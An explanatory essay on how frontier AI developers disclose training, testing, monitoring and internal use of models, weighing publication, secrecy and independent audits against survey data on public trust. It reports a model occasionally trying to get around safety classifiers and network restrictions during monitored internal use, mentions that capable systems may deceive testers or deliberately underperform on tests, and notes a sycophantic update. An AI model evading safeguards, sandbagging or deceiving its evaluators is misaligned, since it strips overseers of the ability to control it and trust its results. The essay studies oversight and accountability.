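# Transparency about how frontier AI models are trained, monitored and used, and its effect on public trust

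## How frontier models are built and used, and what outsiders can see

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train most of the best-known ones, and developing one from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI for work and learning, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Much of what those people can learn about how a company trains and monitors its models, and where it uses them, comes from the company's own documents. This raises the questions of whether people distrust the companies because they can see so little, and what outsiders would need to check the companies' claims.

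### One model from data to daily use

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, is a convenient example because two public documents cover it: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which has more than 190 pages, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a short form for the European Union market. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight newer models released between 9 and 18 November alone, but the stages a model goes through have stayed much the same.

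Developers start by collecting text and images, removing duplicates and harmful material, and converting the rest into a form a model can learn from. A company that sorts its data this way must hold a fairly detailed internal inventory, but the public version is far less detailed. In the training summary, Anthropic ticked "more than 10 trillion" for the number of text tokens (words or pieces of words), the form's top bracket, which has no upper limit. Where the form asks for the most relevant internet domains its crawler visited, Anthropic lists kinds of site, such as technical documentation and maths sites, and endings such as .com and .org, but no individual sites. It is more informative elsewhere in the form, disclosing that it may train on users' chats, where users allow it, and on data from employees' use of internal-only versions, and that some material comes from physical texts it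 acquired. Anthropic names none of these sources in the system card's paragraph on training data, so someone who reads only the system card may miss them.

The next stage is pretraining, in which the model works through billions or trillions of examples. When it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in the network. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The finished weights are, for practical purposes, the model. Anyone who stole a copy could run the model on their own hardware, which is why so many security promises concern the weights. The company knows the number of weights, the computing power used and the length of the run, but the training section of the Opus 5 card gives none of these figures. This is not unusual. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025)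 rated thirteen developers, and six of them, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on the indicators for basic model information such as size and architecture.

Pretraining yields a base model, which is not yet a usable assistant. In post-training the developer trains it further on chosen examples and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring process rewards or penalises the output, and the weights shift towards whatever earned a reward. The score may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as a test of whether code works. What the developer rewards strongly influences how the model later behaves, but the card's introduction describes this stage only briefly. Anthropic writes that it aimed for behaviour in line with Claude's "constitution", a statement of the values it wants the model to have, and that workers on outside platforms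 helped by choosing between answers and trying to provoke bad ones. Along the way the company saves "snapshots" of the model and keeps a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, while customers use the finished version with safeguards.

Anthropic begins testing a model before training ends, and it evaluates several snapshots. It uses automated tests, attacks by outside experts (red-teaming) and sometimes trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 tests in-house, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested the model. The system card has one section on the institute's cyber results and another on its alignment tests, which examine whether the model behaves as its developer intends.

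The public mostly gets test scores and the company's interpretation of them. On automated tests related to chemical and biological weapons, Opus 5 performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, and slightly better on some tests, although Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as more dangerous. Anthropic cited additional evidence to conclude that Mythos 5 was stronger in this field and that Opus 5 stayed below the threshold for helping to create novel weapons. Readers can follow this reasoning but have to rely on Anthropic's description of much of the evidence.

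A company's own staff use a model before the public gets it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) focus on what they call privileged tasks: AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models, and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. They count a model as internally deployed if it does such work, even if the company also sells it, because a definition limited to unreleased models would leave out many that do safety-critical jobs. A faulty model doing this work could insert vulnerabilities into code or corrupt its successor's training data.

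Anthropic monitors this internal use and publishes a little of what it finds. Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers (automatic filters) or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to reach a service illegitimately. Anthropic reports that this happened in fewer than 0.01% of the completions (model outputs) it monitored. The card's executive summary does not give the total number of monitored completions, so its readers cannot calculate how many times this happened.

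Charnock and colleagues would like companies to disclose information that outsiders usually lack, including the share of internal computing that goes to these models, how long they run without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Outsiders may not even know that a model exists. Delaney and Acharya (2025) wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the models behind the major AI products each spend months inside the company before release. They added that companies have a growing incentive to keep their best models internal, because a tool that speeds up research is worth more if competitors cannot buy it. They give no dates for particular models to support the claim of "months", but outsiders would struggle to provide them, which is part of the problem the paper describes.

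Developers often give some users earlier or fuller access to a model than others. Google gave cyber defenders access to a new model before other users, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). According to TecAdmin, Anthropic sells one underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 for general customers and as Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, mainly for organisations that pass a vetting process. Members of the public who try the general version therefore see only part of what the underlying model can do.

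The next stage is integration, in which a model is built into products, business processes, public services or the developer's own research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, filters and web access. The rest of the system affects how the model behaves. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's own website, where standing safety instructions accompany each conversation, than through the programming interface (API) without such instructions. Business customers mostly build on the API, directly or through cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* names the trading firm Jump Trading and the software company Box among the users of Fable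 5.2.

Once a model is in use, several parties hold records about it. The developer can track feedback and performance, while the business customer knows what it built with the model and for whom. Someone who writes to a firm's customer-service chatbot may be unable to tell which company's model is answering, and the same problem can arise in healthcare or critical infrastructure, where the stakes are higher. Developers also keep adjusting their systems after release, so a document published at launch covers only the launch version.

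### The documents companies publish

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The Opus 5 card has chapters on catastrophic risk, hacking ability, harmful requests, safety when the model acts on a user's behalf, alignment, model welfare, and general capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, from November 2025, is organised somewhat differently, separating protections trained into the model from protections in the product, such as a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and settings that limit network access. Neither company has to follow a fixed format, and a card can change after publication. Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary of its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had described alignment risk as "low" where the detailed section had "very low",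 and listed the correction in the card's changelog.

Safety frameworks look ahead. A company sets out in one which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies for METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found nine recurring elements:

- thresholds at which a capability would pose severe risk
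- security for the model weights
- safeguards on deployment
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities
- a schedule for those tests
- internal or external oversight
- a procedure for updating the framework

All twelve companies included safeguards on deployment and some form of oversight. Only eight stated conditions under which they would stop developing a model.

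A risk report is a company's written argument, with evidence, about the danger its models pose at a given time. Anthropic periodically publishes one covering all its current models, and uses each new system card to explain whether the new model changes the conclusions. Anthropic's framework defines a lower threshold for weapons risk, which a model reaches if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic says it treats the model as having reached this threshold and lists the protections it applies. It refers readers to the risk report for why it thinks those protections leave the risk "low but still not negligible". Anyone who wants to judge that claim has to read the framework, the system card and the risk report, all of which Anthropic wrote.

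### Four audiences

These documents are written for the public, which can read them but has no right to question the company or request more information. A company is transparent to the public if it publishes enough, in plain enough language, for a non-specialist or a journalist to understand what it is doing. Customers want narrower, more practical information: whether the model suits their purpose, what happens to their data, which settings they control, and when the company will withdraw the version they rely on. A company can tell its customers all of this without disclosing how its own staff use the model.

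Regulators need information that is complete and regular enough to act on, and they can receive material that never becomes public. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Assessors appointed by a company or government to examine something specific need access to the evidence behind the documents. Charnock and colleagues cite the case of David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A published description of those systems would probably not have been enough to find them.

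Charnock and colleagues would therefore give the public high-level summaries and share sensitive details with regulators and trusted third parties under confidentiality. They have good reasons, since details of internal use can reveal a company's research strategy to competitors, and details of safeguards can help an attacker evade them. But they also acknowledge that a company which admits to giving its models a lot of autonomy may attract public or regulatory scrutiny, which gives it a different kind of reason to stay silent. An outsider cannot easily tell which reason mattered more when a company leaves something out. The public must also rely on regulators or assessors instead of the company, and this helps the public only if they can report what they found.

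### Disclosure, verification, trust and trustworthiness

Discussions of transparency often confuse disclosure, verification, trust and trustworthiness, and the monitoring figure for Opus 5 can help separate them. Disclosure was Anthropic publishing the rate of less than 0.01%. Verification would require someone with access to the logs, who did not have to rely on Anthropic's word, to draw a sample and find a similar rate. Trust is an attitude, such as the added confidence a newspaper reader might feel in the company after seeing the figure. Trustworthiness is whether the company deserves that confidence, which depends on whether its monitoring catches what it should and whether the company acts on what it catches. A company can have one of these without the others. A poor monitor would also produce a low rate, which a company could publish honestly. Even successful verification would confirm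 only what the monitor had flagged, and it would not increase trust among people who never heard of it.

AI companies' first voluntary commitments were mainly about disclosure and good conduct. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made commitments at the White House in July 2023 (fact sheet in AGORA, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and eight more joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Under the full text (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023), they were to publish a report on the safety tests and limitations of each model in a significant public release, if it was more powerful than those then available. They were also to limit access to unreleased weights to staff whose jobs required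 it, and to run a programme against insider threats. The reporting commitment covered only public releases, so companies did not have to report on models they kept internal. Researchers at the think tank GovAI questioned how much force such promises would have without legislation (*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korean governments announced commitments from sixteen companies, including firms from China and the Middle East. Each signatory would publish a safety framework, invest in protecting unreleased weights, and refrain from developing or deploying a model whose risks it could not keep below its own thresholds (text in AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The signatories also promised public transparency, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate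 to the benefit, and fuller information for "trusted actors" such as their home governments. Neither text provided for anyone to check whether the companies complied, so researchers later had to piece this together themselves. The Seoul signatories undertook only to explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part in assessing their risks and their adherence to their own frameworks.

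## Arguments about whether openness earns trust

The governments and companies behind the commitments of 2023 and 2024 seem to have assumed that companies that told the public more would deserve and get more trust. Not everyone accepts this. Some people want companies to publish far more than they do. Others want experts to check confidential material on the public's behalf, because most readers cannot judge the raw documents. There is also a case for keeping many details secret, since they can help rivals, thieves or people planning harm. Some critics regard voluntary openness as public relations that postpones binding rules.

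### What trust needs

*Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's Reith Lectures for the BBC, bears on all of these positions. It discusses British hospitals, schools and government departments, which had spent years publishing targets, league tables and reports while people kept telling pollsters that they trusted these institutions less.

O'Neill thinks that people who want to "restore trust" have the wrong aim. "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life," she said in a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* Those who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted too much. She thinks the sensible aim is to trust people who deserve it and not those who don't, judging each matter separately. A parent might trust a schoolteacher to teach arithmetic but not citizenship.

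To place trust well, people need information about a claim and about whoever is making it, and a way to question or check both. Publishing more can make this harder. Large amounts of unsorted material confuse readers, and staff who know that everything they write will become public may write blandly or misleadingly. O'Neill considers deception, rather than secrecy, the enemy of trust; patients, for example, trust doctors who keep confidences.

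In her 2009 speech *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill argued that a system of accountability should give institutions a reason to behave well and give non-experts evidence they can use. Many systems do at most the first. Her example is the medical consent form, which protects the hospital from liability but which many patients cannot understand. A trustworthy doctor who relies on such a form may end up less trusted than if she had given a short, honest account of the treatment. A 190-page system card carries a similar risk. Writing it may make a company more careful, and specialists can use it, but it will not help most of the public decide whether to believe the company.

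O'Neill's evidence that openness has failed is weaker than her account of what trust requires. She points out that reported trust fell as transparency grew, but this does not show that one caused the other. The public may have learned about real failings. Elsewhere in the lectures, she argues that polls are poor evidence of whether trust has fallen, because people keep using the hospitals and police they claim to distrust. If so, the same polls cannot show that transparency damaged trust.

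### The case for publishing more

Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues for publication by citing two releases from spring 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about its safety tests, and until then outsiders could not tell whether it had tested the model for dangerous abilities. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without any system card.

Transformer, a news site about AI, argues that outside experts can spot mistakes that even well-meaning companies make. It also argues that publication gives society time to prepare. If a model can explain new routes to a biological weapon, for example, biosecurity experts and officials need to know immediately. The advocates it quotes want companies to publish test results and forecasts in enough detail for outsiders to evaluate their safety claims, and to protect whistleblowers who expose false claims.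 Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the request is modest because it doesn't tell companies what to do and asks only for the information needed to check whether they are telling the truth.

One of Transformer's examples is not very strong. OpenAI's tests failed to catch an update that made its GPT-4o model sycophantic (too eager to flatter and agree), and Transformer suggests that outside experts might have caught it. But they would have needed to see the testing plan before the update went out, and a document published at launch comes too late. A better example is OpenAI's earlier model o1-preview. OpenAI published its biological risk tests, and an independent analyst who studied them could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Publishing the tests let an outsider find this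 gap in OpenAI's reasoning, but did not provide the evidence needed to settle whether the model was high risk.

The best reply to this case is that hardly anyone reads disclosures. *Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014) reviews research on laws that force companies to reveal information. All three authors favour disclosure, but much of what they found is discouraging. Fewer than 3% of consumers read website privacy policies, while 75% think that having a policy means the site protects their privacy, when its real purpose is often to get them to agree to give privacy up. A published safety framework might likewise reassure people merely by existing.

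Loewenstein and colleagues also offer supporters of publication a good answer, which is that disclosure often changes the company's behavior more than the reader's. An American workplace rule requires employers to tell workers about hazardous chemicals but doesn't ban exposure to them. It appears to affect employers' decisions more than workers', especially where a union can interpret the information. AI companies might likewise take more care if they know that a few researchers and journalists will read closely, which could make them more trustworthy without most people noticing. But disclosure can also make conduct worse, since advisers who have declared a conflict of interest sometimes feel freer to give biased advice.

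### What a company's silence should mean

In theory, readers could learn a good deal from what a company leaves out. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this result in 1981. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, presents it as a game between a salesman and a buyer and describes the proof as essentially Grossman's. The salesman has several pieces of data about his product and earns more if the buyer buys more. He may conceal any of the data or be as vague as he likes, but cannot say anything false.

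If buyers assumed that every seller who published no data had an average product, sellers with better products would gain by publishing theirs. The sellers who stayed silent would then be worse on average, so buyers would lower their estimate of them, and the best of that group would now gain by publishing too. Economists call this process "unravelling", and it continues until only the sellers with the worst products stay silent.

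Milgrom's own proof is shorter. The salesman can always publish everything, so he will choose a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product as full disclosure would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's incentives will not overestimate products on average. Since vague reports never lower the buyer's estimate and cannot raise it on average, they never raise it at all. The buyer ends up knowing everything that matters, and assumes the worst about anything missing.

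The result assumes that disclosure is cheap and truthful, and that the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding something. Milgrom admits this last assumption is extreme. In effect, the buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

For frontier AI, the condition that most clearly fails is that the audience knows what information a company has. Outsiders do not know which tests a company ran, and they may not know that an internal model exists. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, an economics paper, finds that unravelling stops working when the audience is unsure what a speaker knows. The missing system card for GPT-4.1 was an exception, because people expected one and noticed its absence. An agreed list of what companies should publish would make more gaps that visible. Stanford's transparency index already does something like this by giving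 companies zeros for information they leave out.

A company may also say nothing because it doesn't know the answer. *Certification Design with Common Values* cites Dye's 1985 result that if some sellers don't know their own product's quality, sellers of bad products can hide among them. If a company doesn't report how often its monitoring misses something, the public can't tell from its silence whether it never measured the rate or measured it and disliked the result.

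The assumption that sellers tell the truth holds better for some claims than for others. Milgrom had in mind salesmen whose claims could be checked by a product demonstration or were subject to laws against false advertising. Customers can test which requests a chatbot refuses, but no demonstration will show them that the company's model weights are safe from theft. The law may punish a false statement about security, but only if someone discovers that it is false.

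Companies can have reasons to withhold information other than hiding poor practice. Some details would help attackers, and silence can make commercial sense even when publishing costs nothing. Hotz and Xiao (2006) modelled firms whose products differ in several ways and whose customers want different things. In some cases, better information makes customers more sensitive to price, competition drives prices down, and even firms with good products prefer not to disclose. A reader who always assumed the worst about silence would therefore be unfair to some companies.

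Readers can take in only some of the information they are given. Milgrom analysed a version of the game in which the buyer can absorb only some of the data, and the salesman reports the most favourable items. Milgrom's buyer remains suspicious of the rest, but real people often do not. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple game of this kind in a laboratory. Senders revealed good news and hid bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was missing unless they got repeated feedback. Film studios also benefit from this lack of suspicion. Loewenstein and colleagues describe research on films that studios did not show to critics before release, usually because they expected bad reviews. These films initially did better than films that critics had seen and panned.

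*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviewed evidence from healthcare, education and finance and concluded that unravelling often does not happen in practice. Silence therefore probably hurts AI companies less than the theory predicts, and readers cannot rely on market pressure to make companies disclose bad news.

### The case for withholding details

Charnock and colleagues' worries about competitors and attackers apply to more than internal use. A company cannot take back what it publishes or choose who reads it. For example, an exact account of which staff and systems can access the model weights would help someone planning to steal them.

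The risk of misuse is probably the most persuasive reason for AI companies to keep some information secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for much more outside scrutiny of these companies, yet accepts that many details are "legitimately confidential". Criminals and states already misuse AI systems, so companies already withhold details of their threat models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (accounts of how someone might use a model to build or deploy one). O'Neill's point about doctors also supports some secrecy, since an organisation can keep secrets without deceiving anybody. A commenter on the Transformer article worried that compulsory disclosure might drive models "underground", leaving the public knowing even less.

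Companies can easily stretch the argument, which justifies withholding particular details but rarely a whole subject. For instance, the total number of outputs that Anthropic's monitors examined seems unlikely to help a thief or a bioterrorist. The commercial argument also deserves less weight than the security one when the public's safety is at stake, because information that helps a rival does not necessarily harm the public.

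Outsiders cannot tell whether a company left out a test result because it is dangerous to publish or because it is embarrassing, so even an honest company comes under suspicion. It has something to gain from letting an independent reviewer see the material. The reasons for secrecy justify limiting who sees the evidence, but they do not require the company to keep it from everyone outside.

### The case for confidential checking

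Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors use non-public information to verify AI companies' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. Companies already open their files to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers (people paid to try to break into a computer system). Part of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report, while others would get a summary or a redacted version.

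Brundage and colleagues expect public information to become less useful over time. Tests of public products will miss internal models and versions reserved for selected customers. As systems get more complex, their outputs will reveal less about how they work, and more capable systems may deceive their testers or deliberately do badly on tests. Companies also have poor incentives to judge themselves, because the people who decide whether a model is safe enough are under pressure to release it. Brundage and colleagues point to tests by British and American government institutes, which found problems that developers fixed before release.

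They also argue that a credible audit would let customers reward careful developers. A careful developer spends more on safety than a careless one, but both can publish the same reassuring claims. If customers cannot tell them apart, the careful developer gets nothing for the extra spending.

An obvious objection to auditing is that the public then has to trust the auditor. O'Neill doubts that the question of who guards the guardians has a complete answer. Dranove and Jin recall the complaint that bond-rating agencies ignored systemic risk and rated firms as sound before the 2008 financial crisis. They also mention stock analysts who work for the firms bringing the shares to market. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work at organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and these organisations would presumably get more work if companies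 adopted the proposal. The co-authors would want auditors to declare this kind of interest, though having it doesn't make them wrong.

Brundage and colleagues would address this problem by making auditors disclose financial ties, imposing waiting periods on people who move between auditing and industry, and standardising contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. They also grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on the company's word. They call for an urgent search for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. But a fee from the company need not make an audit unreliable. In 1894 American fire insurers founded the testing bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories, and it charged a fee for testing electrical devices. The insurers stood to lose money if a faulty device caused a fire, so they had good reason to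 want accurate tests.

### How far a claim or an audit should move a reader

The following example is an illustration, and its numbers describe no real company. A reader gives a 50% chance to the claim "this safeguard works". The company would say so 98% of the time if it were true, and 80% of the time if it were false. (It need not be lying in the second case, since companies can be wrong about their own safeguards.)

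Suppose there are 2,000 such safeguards, half of which work. The companies vouch for 980 of the 1,000 that work and 800 of the 1,000 that fail. Of the 1,780 they vouch for, 980 work, which is 55%. A company's assurance therefore raises the reader's confidence that a safeguard works only from 50% to 55%.

An independent auditor examines the 1,780 safeguards and passes 95% of the working ones and 30% of the failing ones. Since 931 working and 240 failing safeguards pass, a reader can be about 80% confident that a safeguard that passes works. If the company instead chooses an auditor who passes the same share of working safeguards but 60% of the failing ones, 480 failing safeguards pass and the reader's confidence should be only about 66%. In odds, starting from 1 to 1, the independent audit gives 1 × (0.98 ÷ 0.80) × (0.95 ÷ 0.30), or about 3.9 to 1, and the company's auditor gives about 1.9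 to 1.

| What the reader learns | Chance that the safeguard works |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| The company says it works | 55% |
| The company says so, and its chosen auditor agrees | 66% |
| The company says so, and an independent auditor agrees | 80% |
| The company says so, and an independent auditor disagrees | 8% |
| The company says nothing, and the reader notices | 9% |

The last row is a small example of the Grossman–Milgrom result. The company would nearly always have spoken if the safeguard worked, so its silence is strong evidence that the safeguard doesn't work. A reader who doesn't notice the silence stays at 50%, which is much better for the company.

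A company can get a similar benefit without a lax auditor. Suppose it can hire up to three of the strict auditors in turn, their mistakes are independent, and it publishes only a pass. About 66% of failing safeguards would eventually get a pass, so a published pass should make a reader only about 65% confident that the safeguard works. A reader who doesn't know about the earlier failures will still be 80% confident. This is why rules against shopping for auditors matter so much, and readers need to know who chose the auditor as well as what the auditor concluded.

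The example overstates the value of audits by assuming that the auditor's mistakes are unrelated to the company's. An auditor who relies on the company's own logs will tend to repeat its errors, so a pass should count for less. But published detail can count for more than a bare claim if a company with a failing safeguard would struggle to produce the same detail.

### Openness as public relations

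In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their models were dangerous, and called for regulation and for independent tests before release. The Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) quotes several critics who questioned their motives. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads an AI safety advocacy group, said that such talk is a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will for action. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, thought the companies were courting investors before their stock market listings and using safety to build a "moat" against smaller competitors.

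Conrad Stosz, who once led the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made a narrower criticism. He noted that the companies were not asking for more oversight from the center, the government agency that tests some companies' models. According to the Associated Press, they were promising to set their own terms for audits and choose particular evaluators. Stosz works at Transluce and co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, so he does not oppose outside checks. He wants to know whether evaluators can investigate thoroughly without losing their independence, which in the illustration is the difference between 66% and 80%.

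Loewenstein and colleagues note that policymakers often promote disclosure as an attractive alternative to harder regulation, even though there is little data to show that it works. Transformer recommends transparency partly because it is "much lighter-touch than actual regulation". People who want binding rules worry that a legislature might therefore decide that publication is enough. Dranove and Jin count a seller's statements as quality disclosure only if someone can independently verify them, and treat the rest as marketing. Much of what AI companies currently publish about their internal practices would fail that test.

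In reply, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's spokesperson pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause sets a company back against its rivals, so it is better evidence of seriousness than an essay. Voluntary openness is also hard to blame for the absence of federal rules when President Trump opposes new AI regulation and has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX". Even self-interested openness may help prepare for legislation. Brundage and colleagues argue that early norms about access and disclosure shape what formal oversight can later require.

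It is hard to say whether openness has delayed binding rules or brought them closer, because nobody can observe what governments would have done if the companies had stayed quiet. The objection seems fair when companies pick their own examiners and write the terms, but it seems much weaker as a reason to publish nothing.

An essay in IPS Journal suggests a different reason why companies may be unable to earn trust by themselves. Most people cannot assess safety claims about machine learning, so their trust depends partly on their confidence in the institutions that develop and regulate it. The essay compares AI with genetically modified food. In surveys, 88% of scientists considered the food safe, but by 2020 only 27% of Americans did. The essay recommends that technology companies help governments design effective regulation instead of weakening the institutions that would enforce it, as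 some have done. The comparison cannot prove that weak confidence in regulators caused the gap between scientists and the public. But if the essay is right, a company could publish a great deal, and even pass a good audit, without winning over people who have no confidence in the authorities supervising it.

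## What opinion surveys show about trust in AI companies

Polls find plenty of distrust of AI companies, which is consistent with the idea that secrecy causes distrust. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked American adults how much trust they had in the leaders of AI companies. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) reports that 3% had a lot, 21% had some, 29% had "not so much" and 45% had none at all. The sample was 1,202 adults, according to 최's article for the Korean news site Newspim, *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*.

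Other national polls that year covered different topics. A Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, was about preventing harm. A poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, was about how fast AI is developing, and was reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), published in August, covered how people felt about the growing use of AI in daily life.

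| Poll and dates (2026) | Adults | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September | 1,202 | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% little or none, 24% a lot or some |
| Reuters/Ipsos in The Straits Times, four days to 20 September | 1,277 | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they have not |
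| AP-NORC in the Los Angeles Times, published 8 October | – | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June | 3,488 | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |

Only Quinnipiac's question in this table measures trust in the people who run the companies. Someone can think AI is moving too fast, or fear for their job, and still trust the companies. The Reuters/Ipsos question comes closer because it is about the companies' conduct, but respondents who said yes might have thought the companies were dishonest, careless or not capable enough. Publishing more test results might reassure people who suspect companies of hiding something, but it would do little for those who think the technology is arriving too quickly.

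Two YouGov questions show how much wording matters. On YouGov's British site, *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) asked on 25 September about companies' ability to control their models and to stop people using them to hack confidential data. This question is mostly about competence, and it combines two tasks, so someone confident about only one of them has no good answer. YouGov's American question of 13 November, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), asked about the leaders of major AI companies and is closer to a question about honesty and character. Although it uses the word "trustworthy", it measures how much people trust these leaders, not whether the leaders deserve that trust.

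Results for individual leaders are less reliable. In August, CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted particular technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. About 76% distrusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic, compared with around 70% for Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names*. But Amodei did best of the three in a May survey of 1,566 registered voters. His net rating was −33, compared with −51 for Altman and −66 for Zuckerberg, according to Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a consultancy's press release. The respondents' ages may explain some of the difference. The CNBC survey also seems to have had no "don't know" option, since its figures for Microsoft's Satya Nadella, 35% trust and 65% distrust, add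 up to 100%. People who had never heard of Amodei may therefore have answered that they didn't trust him.

### Questions about secrecy and independent checks

Few pollsters ask about secrecy directly, but Quinnipiac did in March. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) reports that 76% of the 1,397 adults polled thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, while 12% thought they were doing enough. The question covers any business that uses AI, including a bank with a chatbot, so the results do not show what people think specifically of the few companies that train frontier models.

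The answers on transparency had hardly changed since April 2025, but over the same eleven months the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. If growing annoyance at secrecy had driven that rise, the transparency figure would probably have risen too. Secrecy could still have contributed, since the same level of annoyance may matter more as people encounter AI more often.

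In the same March poll, knowing more about AI seemed to go with both more worry about it and more trust in what it produces. Among those who said they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. A quarter of the first group thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, twice the share in the second. This is only a rough test of whether people would worry less if they knew more, because respondents rated their own knowledge, and knowing about AI is different from knowing what a company does internally.

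Surveys find large majorities in favor of safety requirements for AI companies. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89% would require companies to publish the safety-test results of their most powerful systems, and 89% wanted an independent review before deployment. Respondents could support both, so the results don't show which they would prefer. In 2025 Gallup found that 72% wanted independent experts to carry out safety tests, while 16% would let each company write its own rules. Quinnipiac's September question was a harder test of support because it mentioned a drawback, and 86% still supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

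This is good evidence that people want outside checks, but weaker evidence that the lack of them causes distrust. Most people presumably want restaurants inspected for hygiene, but they are still happy to eat out. Proposals for safety tests also sound sensible to almost everyone, including people who have never thought about what AI companies publish.

Some surveys point to suspicion about AI companies' motives. Verasight found that 43% thought industry-drafted regulations were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. In a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,064 adults in May (CBS News, 2026), 78% said AI companies were trying to encourage AI's use to replace human workers, 78% to give themselves more power, and 71% to make scientific and medical advances. At least 49% must therefore have thought the companies were seeking both power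 and scientific and medical advances. More disclosure would not necessarily win over people who are suspicious, because a company that published an honest plan to automate office work would confirm what many of them already fear.

Open-ended interviews avoid suggesting answers to people. When YouGov used an AI interviewer to talk to Americans about AI, 32% raised corporate responsibility, a topic that included profit motives, transparency and the need for leaders to explain their products' limits. That grouping is too broad to show how many were concerned about secrecy. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) is a better model for pollsters who want to measure that concern, because it separates these complaints. One statement is that American AI companies are "upfront about the limitations and potential risks of their products", while three others cover sincere interest in limiting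 harm, quick responses to harm and credible leaders.

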